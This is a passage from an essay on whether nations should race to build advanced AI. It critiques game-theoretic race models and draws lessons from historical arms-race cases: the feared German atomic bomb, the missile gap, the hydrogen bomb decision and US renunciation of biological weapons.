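All these conclusions depend on the payoffs the modelers chose. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula, so safety work that slows a country down can only lower its payoff, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misaligned AI is a future one. That may describe how some governments think, but the model can't show that they are right, because the formula leaves out the danger that the argument is about.

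Grace says that all her parameters are made up, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers in their matrices. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, but not to determine how much trust an agreement needs or whether a 20% chance of cheating by the other side should stop us from signing. To settle those questions, someone has to judge how much worse extinction is than defeat, which no experiment can establish, and how likely each is, which experts disagree about widely.

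Leaders also act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think perceived risk is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. Their evidence shows wider concern among researchers and the public, but is less convincing about the few people who would decide whether to race. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, just as some people during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism.

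Two governments that estimate the risk differently can be playing different games. Suppose, with Grace's payoffs, that one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 60%. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would prefer to hold back if the first did too, but it sees that the first will build, so it builds as well, although it thinks the result will probably be ruin. Both would still gain from an enforceable agreement. Without one, the second government's best hope is to persuade the first that the risk is above 45%, and building faster is a poor way to do that.

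A government can also be wrong about whether its rival is building. At a 50% risk, building in response to a rival that really is building reduces the expected loss from 10 units to 6. If the rival was never building, the government faced no loss to begin with, and building creates a 50% chance of destroying everything.

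## The German bomb and the missile gap: racing against rivals who were not racing

American officials have at least twice sped up work on a dangerous technology because they wrongly believed that a rival was racing to build it. In the 1940s the United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Nazi Germany would have one first. In the late 1950s it hurried to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, because it feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, used both cases to warn people who work on AI. He worried that they would one day call for a sprint out of fear of a Chinese sprint that might not exist.

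### The fear of a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. By the summer of 1939, chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom, and Szilard and his colleagues wanted the American government to pay attention. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), dated August 2, contains only two pieces of evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and scientists at a Berlin institute, where the son of a senior German official worked, were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein called powerful new bombs conceivable, "though much less certain" than a chain reaction. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone, perhaps unofficially, to keep the government in touch with the physicists, help secure uranium ore and find money for laboratories.

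Belfield describes this letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, but Einstein asked for much less. Roosevelt approved a larger effort only in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. By then many of the physicists feared that Germany was up to two years ahead. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, unless they knew otherwise, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them.

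This was a guess, but a reasonable one in 1939. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have done. It concludes that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that an aggressive project started by about mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944. The bomb the physicists feared was therefore unlikely but possible.

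### What Germany decided and when the Allies knew

Germany never started such a project. In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, its leaders ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war, and the army decided to hand its uranium program back to a civilian research council. In June 1942, Werner Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not expect to deliver a bomb in time to affect the war. Speer instead backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks. The whole wartime nuclear program cost an estimated 10 million marks.

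Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Popp and colleagues argue that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function, so there was no bomb program that could have failed. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, thinks the Germans understood the basics better than Popp allows, since German army experts estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, which is about right. But none of these historians thinks Germany had an industrial project, and without one it could not have won a race.

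Britain may have known this almost at once. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, says British intelligence received several independent reports in mid-1942. Paul Rosbaud, a spy in Berlin, reported the decision within days. German physicists visiting Norway told the resistance that there was no bomb project. A source at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for nuclear research, reported that it was going to two separate addresses rather than one large facility. German journals also began to print fission papers that the authorities had held back since 1940 or 1941. Watson claims that Britain did not tell the Americans until the end of 1943, partly to protect its sources and partly because some officials feared the news would weaken the Allied effort. This is one popular historian's account, and his claim that the bomb might never have been built if Britain had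 shared the news is speculation.

Better evidence supports the claim that the Allies could have learned a lot with little effort. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, went through these journals for the first few years of the war and was reassured by what he found. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published in 1943. The Americans probably never made a systematic study.

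When such evidence did reach them, they could explain it away. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, scientific director at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, and warned that the ignorance in it might be faked. That was a sensible caution about one paper, but it would have been less convincing about 500, because faking that many would have taken up the time of the scientists who were supposedly building the bomb.

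Secrecy made the belief harder to test. The Manhattan Project's leaders could not tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, so American intelligence officers did not know what to look for in Germany. The army did not create a special unit to investigate, the Alsos Mission, until late 1943. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that the Germans did not have a bomb and were "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes him.

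### Why the work continued, and the man who left

The United States learned this about eight months before it had a bomb. The first of its three plutonium reactors had started up only in late September 1944, and its uranium plant would not have enough material for a bomb until the following summer. Popp and colleagues say there could be "no question but to continue", because the project had become so large and expensive. But finishing the bomb would not recover the money already spent, and almost all the harm that nuclear weapons might do was still in the future.

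Officials had other reasons to go on, since the war with Japan continued and a bomb might end it, but the argument was no longer about a rival's lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his memoir that there was "not even the remotest possibility" that Japan had enough uranium for a weapon (Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis each month* (2025) reprints the passage). Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for a first strike. He thinks people often miss this shift, and so wrongly conclude that scientists such as Szilard had changed their minds when they later protested.

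Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. That year he realized that fission might make a bomb possible, and he agonized over whether to work on one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he asked his old professor in Warsaw, who would not advise him but said he would not work on a bomb himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat decided that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and he proposed the work to Chadwick. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944.

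Two months later Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir of leaving the project, Rotblat recalls feeling "the sense of betrayal of an ally". He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Seeing how many people and how much time the United States needed, Rotblat reasoned that Germany could hardly build a bomb in the middle of a losing war.

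News from Chadwick that the Germans were not working on a bomb settled the matter. In the 1989 interview, Rotblat dated this to October 1944. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, questioned the date because it was earlier than the Alsos findings, but Rotblat was certain. A 2005 piece in The New York Review of Books, which draws on emails with Rotblat, says the news came from Alsos. If Rotblat was right about October, Chadwick may have passed on what British intelligence already believed.

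Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission, for reasons unrelated to the project. The agents had recorded dates for conversations that he could prove never happened. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York. Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked as a nuclear planner, wrote that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he talked, and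 The New York Review of Books says that they threatened to arrest him. Rotblat's own account mentions neither threat.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat later listed the reasons that others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

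The belief in a German lead was therefore not self-sealing in the strict sense. Groves's own unit looked for evidence against it, found some and accepted it. But nobody had decided beforehand what to do if the Germans turned out not to be ahead, and only one man changed his plans when this became clear. By then the German threat was also no argument against what the dissenters wanted. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. Belfield says that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching the president.

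The American effort did not provoke Germany into racing, largely because the Germans did not know about it. Rosbaud reported that they thought neither the Americans nor the British had the skill to build a bomb. But the project did help start a race with the Soviet Union. Belfield credits espionage for how quickly the Soviets tested their own bomb, four years after the war. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is a guess, but Wellerstein notes that no country has since gone from decision to weapon so quickly.

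### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, a study by a panel of experts for the White House, warned of a coming "missile gap". Analysts at RAND, which advised the Air Force, feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate and open to attack or blackmail. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

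American agencies never agreed on the size of the missile gap. In their joint estimate of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was making and had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range. They therefore based their forecasts partly on reasoning about what Soviet planners would want. The table compares these forecasts, some taken from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with what the agencies believed in September 1961.

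| Agency | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | September 1961 estimate of current strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | about 50 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10 to 25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10 to 25 |

As late as June 1961, the agencies jointly estimated that there were 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. They cut this sharply on September 21, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors have blacked out most references to its sources, but the CIA later reprinted it in a volume on Corona, the first American spy satellite. Ellsberg, who was working at RAND, remembered an even lower number, exactly four missiles at one site, against about forty American ICBMs. The published text doesn't give that figure, although its low estimate allows for only a few launchers. Belfield links the four missiles to the June estimate,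 but the large cut came in September. The United States was ahead on any of these figures except the Air Force's.

The agencies now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. In the same estimate, they judged that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. So the Soviet Union was building many missiles, but very few that could reach the United States. The agencies still expected it to want several hundred ICBMs eventually.

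### Dissent, secrecy and Ellsberg's judgement

The best criticism of the missile gap was in the government's own documents. In a footnote to the 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Analysts had looked for missile bases and had not found them, and he thought that should have counted. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, say that the government sidelined such dissent from the Army and Navy. The dissenters were right that the estimate was too high, though the Army and Navy forecast for mid-1961 was still at least twice the number the agencies later accepted.

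The Air Force argued from what it took to be Soviet character. Its intelligence chief wrote in 1960 that Soviet doctrine, history and behavior showed that the Soviet Union would seek military superiority over the United States. Someone who reasons this way can always say that missing missiles have not been found yet. But the Air Force cut its missile estimate for mid-1961 from 200 to about 50 after the new evidence came in, so its belief was resistant to evidence but not completely self-sealing.

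The fear of a gap was also a poor argument against mutual limits. If the Soviet Union had already decided on a small force, an agreement to keep both sides' ICBMs few might have required it to give up little for a while. The real obstacle in 1958 was that nobody could have checked compliance, and satellites had begun to remove that obstacle by 1961. Yet the United States did not slow its missile program when the gap disappeared. Belfield suggests that the scare brought the American ICBM build-up forward by about five years, judging by when the Soviet Union began its own. That timing is consistent with each side arming in response to the other but does not prove it, since the Soviet Union was already developing a better missile.

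Belfield blames secrecy for keeping the myth alive, noting that the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. But secrecy matters less here than in the case of the German bomb, because the missile buildup continued after the truth became public. On October 21, a month after the revision, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech, influenced by Ellsberg, to let the Soviet Union know that the United States knew there was no gap.

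Ellsberg came to regard his years on the problem as a terrible mistake. He and his colleagues had worked seventy-hour weeks, and he did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, he wrote that they had been "countering an illusory threat", and that "unintentionally, yet inexcusably" they had made the world less safe. The Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States was from 1959 to 1962, and it had not tried. To Ellsberg, this almost demolished the idea that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest as Hitler had been.

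That inference is only partly convincing. The agencies' explanation, that the first Soviet missile was too clumsy to deploy in large numbers, would apply to an aggressive government as well as a cautious one. Still, a government determined to strike first would probably have built the clumsy missile anyway, as the Air Force expected it to.

### Was it a mistake to start?

Belfield concedes that the atomic scientists were "arguably right" to join the project given what they knew at the time. Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists were surely right to support a sprint in 1942. One reader of Belfield's essay thought he had still underrated the risk of not racing. The reader argued that if the fears had been correct, a murderous regime would have been the first to have nuclear weapons, and that it was reasonable to act on the worst case under that much uncertainty.

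Rough numbers show how strong this reply is. Suppose a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times as bad as the harm of inventing nuclear weapons some years early, and an American bomb would have prevented half of that harm. The project was then worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 2%, and someone in 1940 could easily have thought it was. But by the same calculation, the project was no longer worth continuing once the chance fell well below 2%, as it had by the end of 1944, unless the weapon had another purpose that could justify it. People who start a project because of a small chance of disaster should therefore say how small the chance would have to become before they stopped, because otherwise they can justify continuing forever by saying they can't be sure.

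There were also other ways to respond to a small chance of a German bomb. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water plant that supplied Germany, and better intelligence would have cost very little compared with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4% of the American economy. The calculation changes again if the sprint itself could cause the disaster, as in Katzke and Futerman's comparison of building superintelligence with waiting.

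Another reader, Stefan, objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and only briefly mentioned those that did not. Belfield agreed that his essay could not show how often governments wrongly believe they are in a race. He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people check whether they are in a race before they speed up, and he said he would like someone to study the question properly. He had also mentioned the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers while wrongly expecting the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range ones, but a third selected case does little more to show how common such mistakes are.

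American intelligence has also made the opposite mistake. Houghton, a historian of scientific intelligence, points out that the United States correctly judged in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time, but then failed to foresee how soon the Soviet Union would get one. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came almost four years before American experts expected it. Anyone who had concluded from the German case that feared rivals are usually not racing would have been just as surprised.

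## The hydrogen bomb: racing against a rival who did build it

The Americans who warned in 1949 that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb were right. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start fusion in light ones, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. Within weeks, a few American scientists and officials were pressing for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". Soviet physicists were already studying one. Because the warning was correct, this is the best historical case for the lead argument, and a good test of whether "we must build it first" follows from "they will build it".

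### The advisers who said no

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, asked its General Advisory Committee (1949) for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of nine scientists, eight of whom met on October 29 and 30. The committee wanted more work on tactical atomic weapons and on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes fission more efficient. It also gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years. But its members all agreed that an all-out effort to develop the Super would be wrong at that time.

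Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. The bomb would destroy 20 to 100 times the area that an atomic bomb could, and they thought using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians. They had two answers to the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway: an American program would not deter the Soviets from building one, and if they ever used a Super, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped to set an example that would limit war.

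That hope was the weakest part of their case. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to both Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they expected Soviet leaders to follow the example. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope. Oppenheimer also had trouble defending the absolute refusal. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said at his 1954 security hearing that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, but then had to admit that he had signed a statement that a super bomb should never be produced.

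The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote a separate annex. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect the test any country would need late in development. Fermi and Rabi didn't say in the annex what the United States should do if the Soviets refused, but the committee explained in the main report that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi were therefore proposing something close to mutual restraint, unlike the majority, who proposed unilateral restraint.

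### The case for building it first

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) stated the lead argument in its purest form. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not, and that a unilateral American decision to hold back would not stop others from developing it. The physicist Edward Teller had been the bomb's leading advocate for years. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advocates thought Soviet success was only a matter of time. If the United States abstained, they reasoned, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering.

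Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, predicted in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb. If the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take this as a sign of hostile intent. He also argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds. The Air Force later made a similar argument about missiles, also based on Soviet character.

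Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the fullest case. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, a letter of November 1949, he accused the Super's opponents of inconsistency because they singled it out as especially horrible but held that existing bombs would be an adequate reply to it. He argued that the special horror made sense only if the Super was far more destructive than existing bombs, in which case they could not be an adequate reply. He calculated that the United States would need about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy.

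This was a good objection, but the opponents had an answer. To deter an attack, a country has to be able to destroy what the attacker values most, not as many square miles as the attacker could destroy. Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. McMahon mentioned these figures himself, but replied that Soviet industry was growing and that the Super would also be useful against fleets, air bases and armies.

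The commissioners voted three to two against building the bomb. Even the two in favor, Strauss and Gordon Dean, suggested first approaching Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, according to the commission's memorandum (Lilienthal, 1949, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President*). McMahon wanted Truman to use a speech at the United Nations to turn public horror at the Super into pressure for international control. Truman did neither, and Bundy found that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

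On January 31, 1950, Truman met Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In a letter to Lilienthal (1950), from the President's Secretary's Files, Truman directed the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said the commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including this one, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

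The men who nodded at Truman's question could not have known that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, because nobody yet knew whether anyone could. As late as August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported that it was still unknown whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The men presumably meant that Soviet physicists were about as likely to succeed as American ones. That was a fair judgement, but Truman's question did not cover what the United States would lose by waiting to find out.

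### What the Soviet Union was doing

Truman's decision may have sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb program, but it did not start it. Yakov Zel'dovich had led a Soviet team of theorists on the problem since 1946. In June 1948 the government assigned a second group to help him, led by Igor Tamm and including Andrei Sakharov (American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*). The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes the decision to make the work a high priority to the success of the atomic test in August 1949. Detailed orders came on February 26, 1950, and called for a one-megaton bomb, equivalent to a million tons of TNT, by 1954. Goncharov (1996), in *The Race Accelerates*, adds that a Soviet committee discussed the project within four days of Truman's directive.

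Sakharov became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the nuclear program, from going ahead. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and tried to exploit it either way. Sakharov was too junior in 1950 to know what Stalin was thinking, but he understood the system well and had no wish to justify the arms race. If he was right, the Soviet leaders' distrust was self-sealing, because they would not have accepted any American restraint as good faith.

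His testimony is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because even a government that expects to be tricked may accept an agreement if it can detect violations itself.

The main tests took place in this order:

| Date | Test | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | Mike (US) | more than 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, about 80 tons, not a usable weapon |
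| November 1952 | King (US) | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb without fusion |
| August 12, 1953 | RDS-6s, or "Joe-4" (USSR) | 0.4 megatons | Layers of uranium and fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft |
| March 1, 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, readily adaptable for aircraft |
| November 22, 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | 1.6 megatons, deliberately reduced by about half | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

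In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam invented this design in early 1951, and it made bombs of almost unlimited power possible. The Soviet bomb of 1953 did not use their design. The Soviets therefore took either nine months or three years to catch up, depending on which of their tests counts as the first real hydrogen bomb.

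American experts have usually chosen three years. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that this was partly political, because the answer affected whether Oppenheimer's opposition looked reckless. They point out that the 1953 bomb got about a fifth of its energy from fusion, the same share as Mike. It was also a practical weapon with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, while the United States had so far tested only an enormous refrigerated apparatus.

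### Could the United States have waited?

York answered this question in his book *The Advisors* and in his 1975 article. He supposed that in 1950 the United States decided not to develop the Super but improved its atomic bombs as the committee advised, and that the Soviet Union ignored the American example. In this scenario, the Soviets test their 0.4-megaton bomb in August 1953, as they really did. They gain no advantage, because the Americans have already tested King, a slightly larger bomb. But the Americans detect the fusion reactions and start a crash program.

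The real American program took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. If the new program took as long, the United States would have tested a similar device in about April 1956. York thought that better computers and the research on boosted bombs might have allowed a test as early as September 1955. In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviets test their two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they really did, so the United States is between two months ahead and five months behind. In his "most probable" world, they do not test one until 1957 or 1958, because no American explosion has shown them that a better design exists.

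Goncharov's history partly supports this second scenario. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish their own bomb. Bravo had a greater effect. It convinced Soviet physicists that the Americans had found an efficient design, and they concluded by elimination that it had to have two stages. They worked out how to use radiation for compression in March and April 1954, within weeks of the test. But they had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, so they might have found it without American help. The United States probably shortened their search by going first, though nobody can say by how much.

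York's worst case, however, somewhat understates how far behind the United States would have been. He compares a device like Mike, which no aircraft could carry, with a Soviet bomb that an aircraft had dropped. The United States actually tested Bravo 16 months after Mike. With the same interval in York's scenario, it would have tested a comparable bomb between January and August 1957, 14 to 21 months after the Soviet Union. A later program might have saved some of this time, since the solid fuel that made Bravo practical was already a familiar idea in 1950.

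York also assumes that the Americans would have invented the two-stage design roughly on schedule. Teller and Ulam thought of it during the final calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had rejected the Super, it might not have run that experiment, so York has to assume that the boosted-bomb test and continuing theoretical work would have taken its place.

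The Soviets also had another way to build a very large bomb. By August 1955, according to Wellerstein and Geist, the Soviets had an enlarged version of their layered design ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. So even in York's most probable world, the Soviet Union might have had a megaton weapon before the United States did. But it would have had very few, because the design used so much scarce material. For that reason, the Soviets dismantled the handful of layered bombs they had made after the two-stage bomb worked.

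The number of bombs matters more than the date of the first test. In a 1952 memorandum that the State Department has since published, the Defense Department wrote that it would be disastrous if the Soviets were first to have "of the order of 100" deliverable hydrogen bombs. York thought the United States could produce weapons faster and that its atomic bombs would protect it in the meantime. If he was right, a Soviet lead of a year or two in testing would have been uncomfortable but probably not decisive.

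Strauss later claimed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense" and accepted York's technical argument. But he thought Truman made the right choice between the two options in front of him, because a president who had renounced the bomb would have suffered enormous political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to achieve a breakthrough. That is a serious reason for a president to hesitate, but it differs from Strauss and McMahon's claim that the country might not survive.

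York put the chance that restraint would have kept hydrogen bombs out of the world well below even. He hoped mainly that a delay would last until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both took arms control more seriously than Truman and Stalin. He thought such a large benefit justified a small risk. The case for starting the Manhattan Project has the same form. If restraint had a 5% chance of preventing hydrogen bombs and a 1% chance of letting the Soviet Union dominate the United States, it was worth trying unless Soviet domination would have been more than six times as bad as a world in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. These percentages are illustrative, and McMahon would have put the second much higher.

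### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy thought Truman should have had a third option: proposing to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear device large enough to leave traces in the international atmosphere. A ban on testing would have amounted to a ban on the weapon, because the General Advisory Committee had found that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. The ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil. It would therefore have avoided the problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare, which is that monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating also exposes military secrets. Both sides could have continued theoretical work. Bundy admitted that hindsight had helped him with the details, but the essential idea was in Fermi and Rabi's annex.

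McMahon objected to relying on detection partly because he had heard that distant instruments would not register deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that fuel the bomb, after an explosion. The commission believed it could detect the first Soviet test, and it was right. By September 1953, a panel that included Fermi had analyzed fallout from the Soviet test, found a substantial thermonuclear reaction and estimated how much energy it had released.

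McMahon also saw no special advantage in learning that the Soviets had nearly succeeded if the United States was too far behind to beat them. This objection is harder to answer, because a country that secretly prepared a bomb and then broke the ban would start with a lead, and the other would have to catch up from theoretical work alone. The ban's safety therefore depended on the same estimates as York's argument for waiting, although the ban would have given the United States a chance of Soviet restraint in return.

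The two governments would also have had to agree on what counted as a thermonuclear test. The United States planned to test a boosted bomb in 1951 and would have had to cancel that test or ask for an exception. The Soviet Union might then have claimed the same exception for its layered bomb, which the physicist Hans Bethe called "a glorified booster".

No official studied any of this for Truman. Bundy blames secrecy, haste and the mistrust that Soviet rejection of earlier plans for international control had created. Oppenheimer told the diplomat George Kennan that a less strict plan would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Fermi and Rabi kept their advice secret, as the rules required, while supporters of the Super lobbied hard. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, tried to stop the first thermonuclear test before it ended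 the chance of a ban. He got as far as Acheson, who thought it was too late. Bundy claims only that nobody tried to find out whether Stalin would have accepted a ban.

McMahon and Truman said that an enforceable system of international control would change their minds, so their position was not strictly self-sealing. But they insisted on a kind of control that the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected, and never examined a kind that the Soviets could have accepted without admitting inspectors. The Joint Chiefs' warning about a "unilateral decision" was a good reply to Oppenheimer and Conant, but it did not answer Fermi and Rabi.

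We now know that the Soviet Union intended to build the hydrogen bomb, but not what the United States would have lost by waiting, because the United States never came second. The closest evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which tested its first two-stage bomb three years after the United States did and had far fewer atomic bombs to rely on in the meantime. The United States did not attack it or force it to surrender. Someone could reply that Stalin would have used such a lead more ruthlessly than Truman and Eisenhower did. But that is a claim about what he would have done with the bomb, and he died before the Soviet Union tested even its layered design.

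## Biological weapons: one side gave them up and the other cheated

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, a step it had refused to take with the hydrogen bomb. Biological weapons spread bacteria or viruses to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops, and both countries had worked on them since at least the Second World War. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built a program that was by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Opponents of an AI slowdown can cite this as proof that rivals exploit restraint. Supporters can reply that the United States came to no obvious harm during about twenty years of Soviet cheating.

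### Why the United States gave them up

The decision began in April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of all chemical and biological weapons because he expected more public criticism. Critics at home and abroad were already attacking the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Wampler (2001), who collected the declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, notes that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also sent studies to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use.

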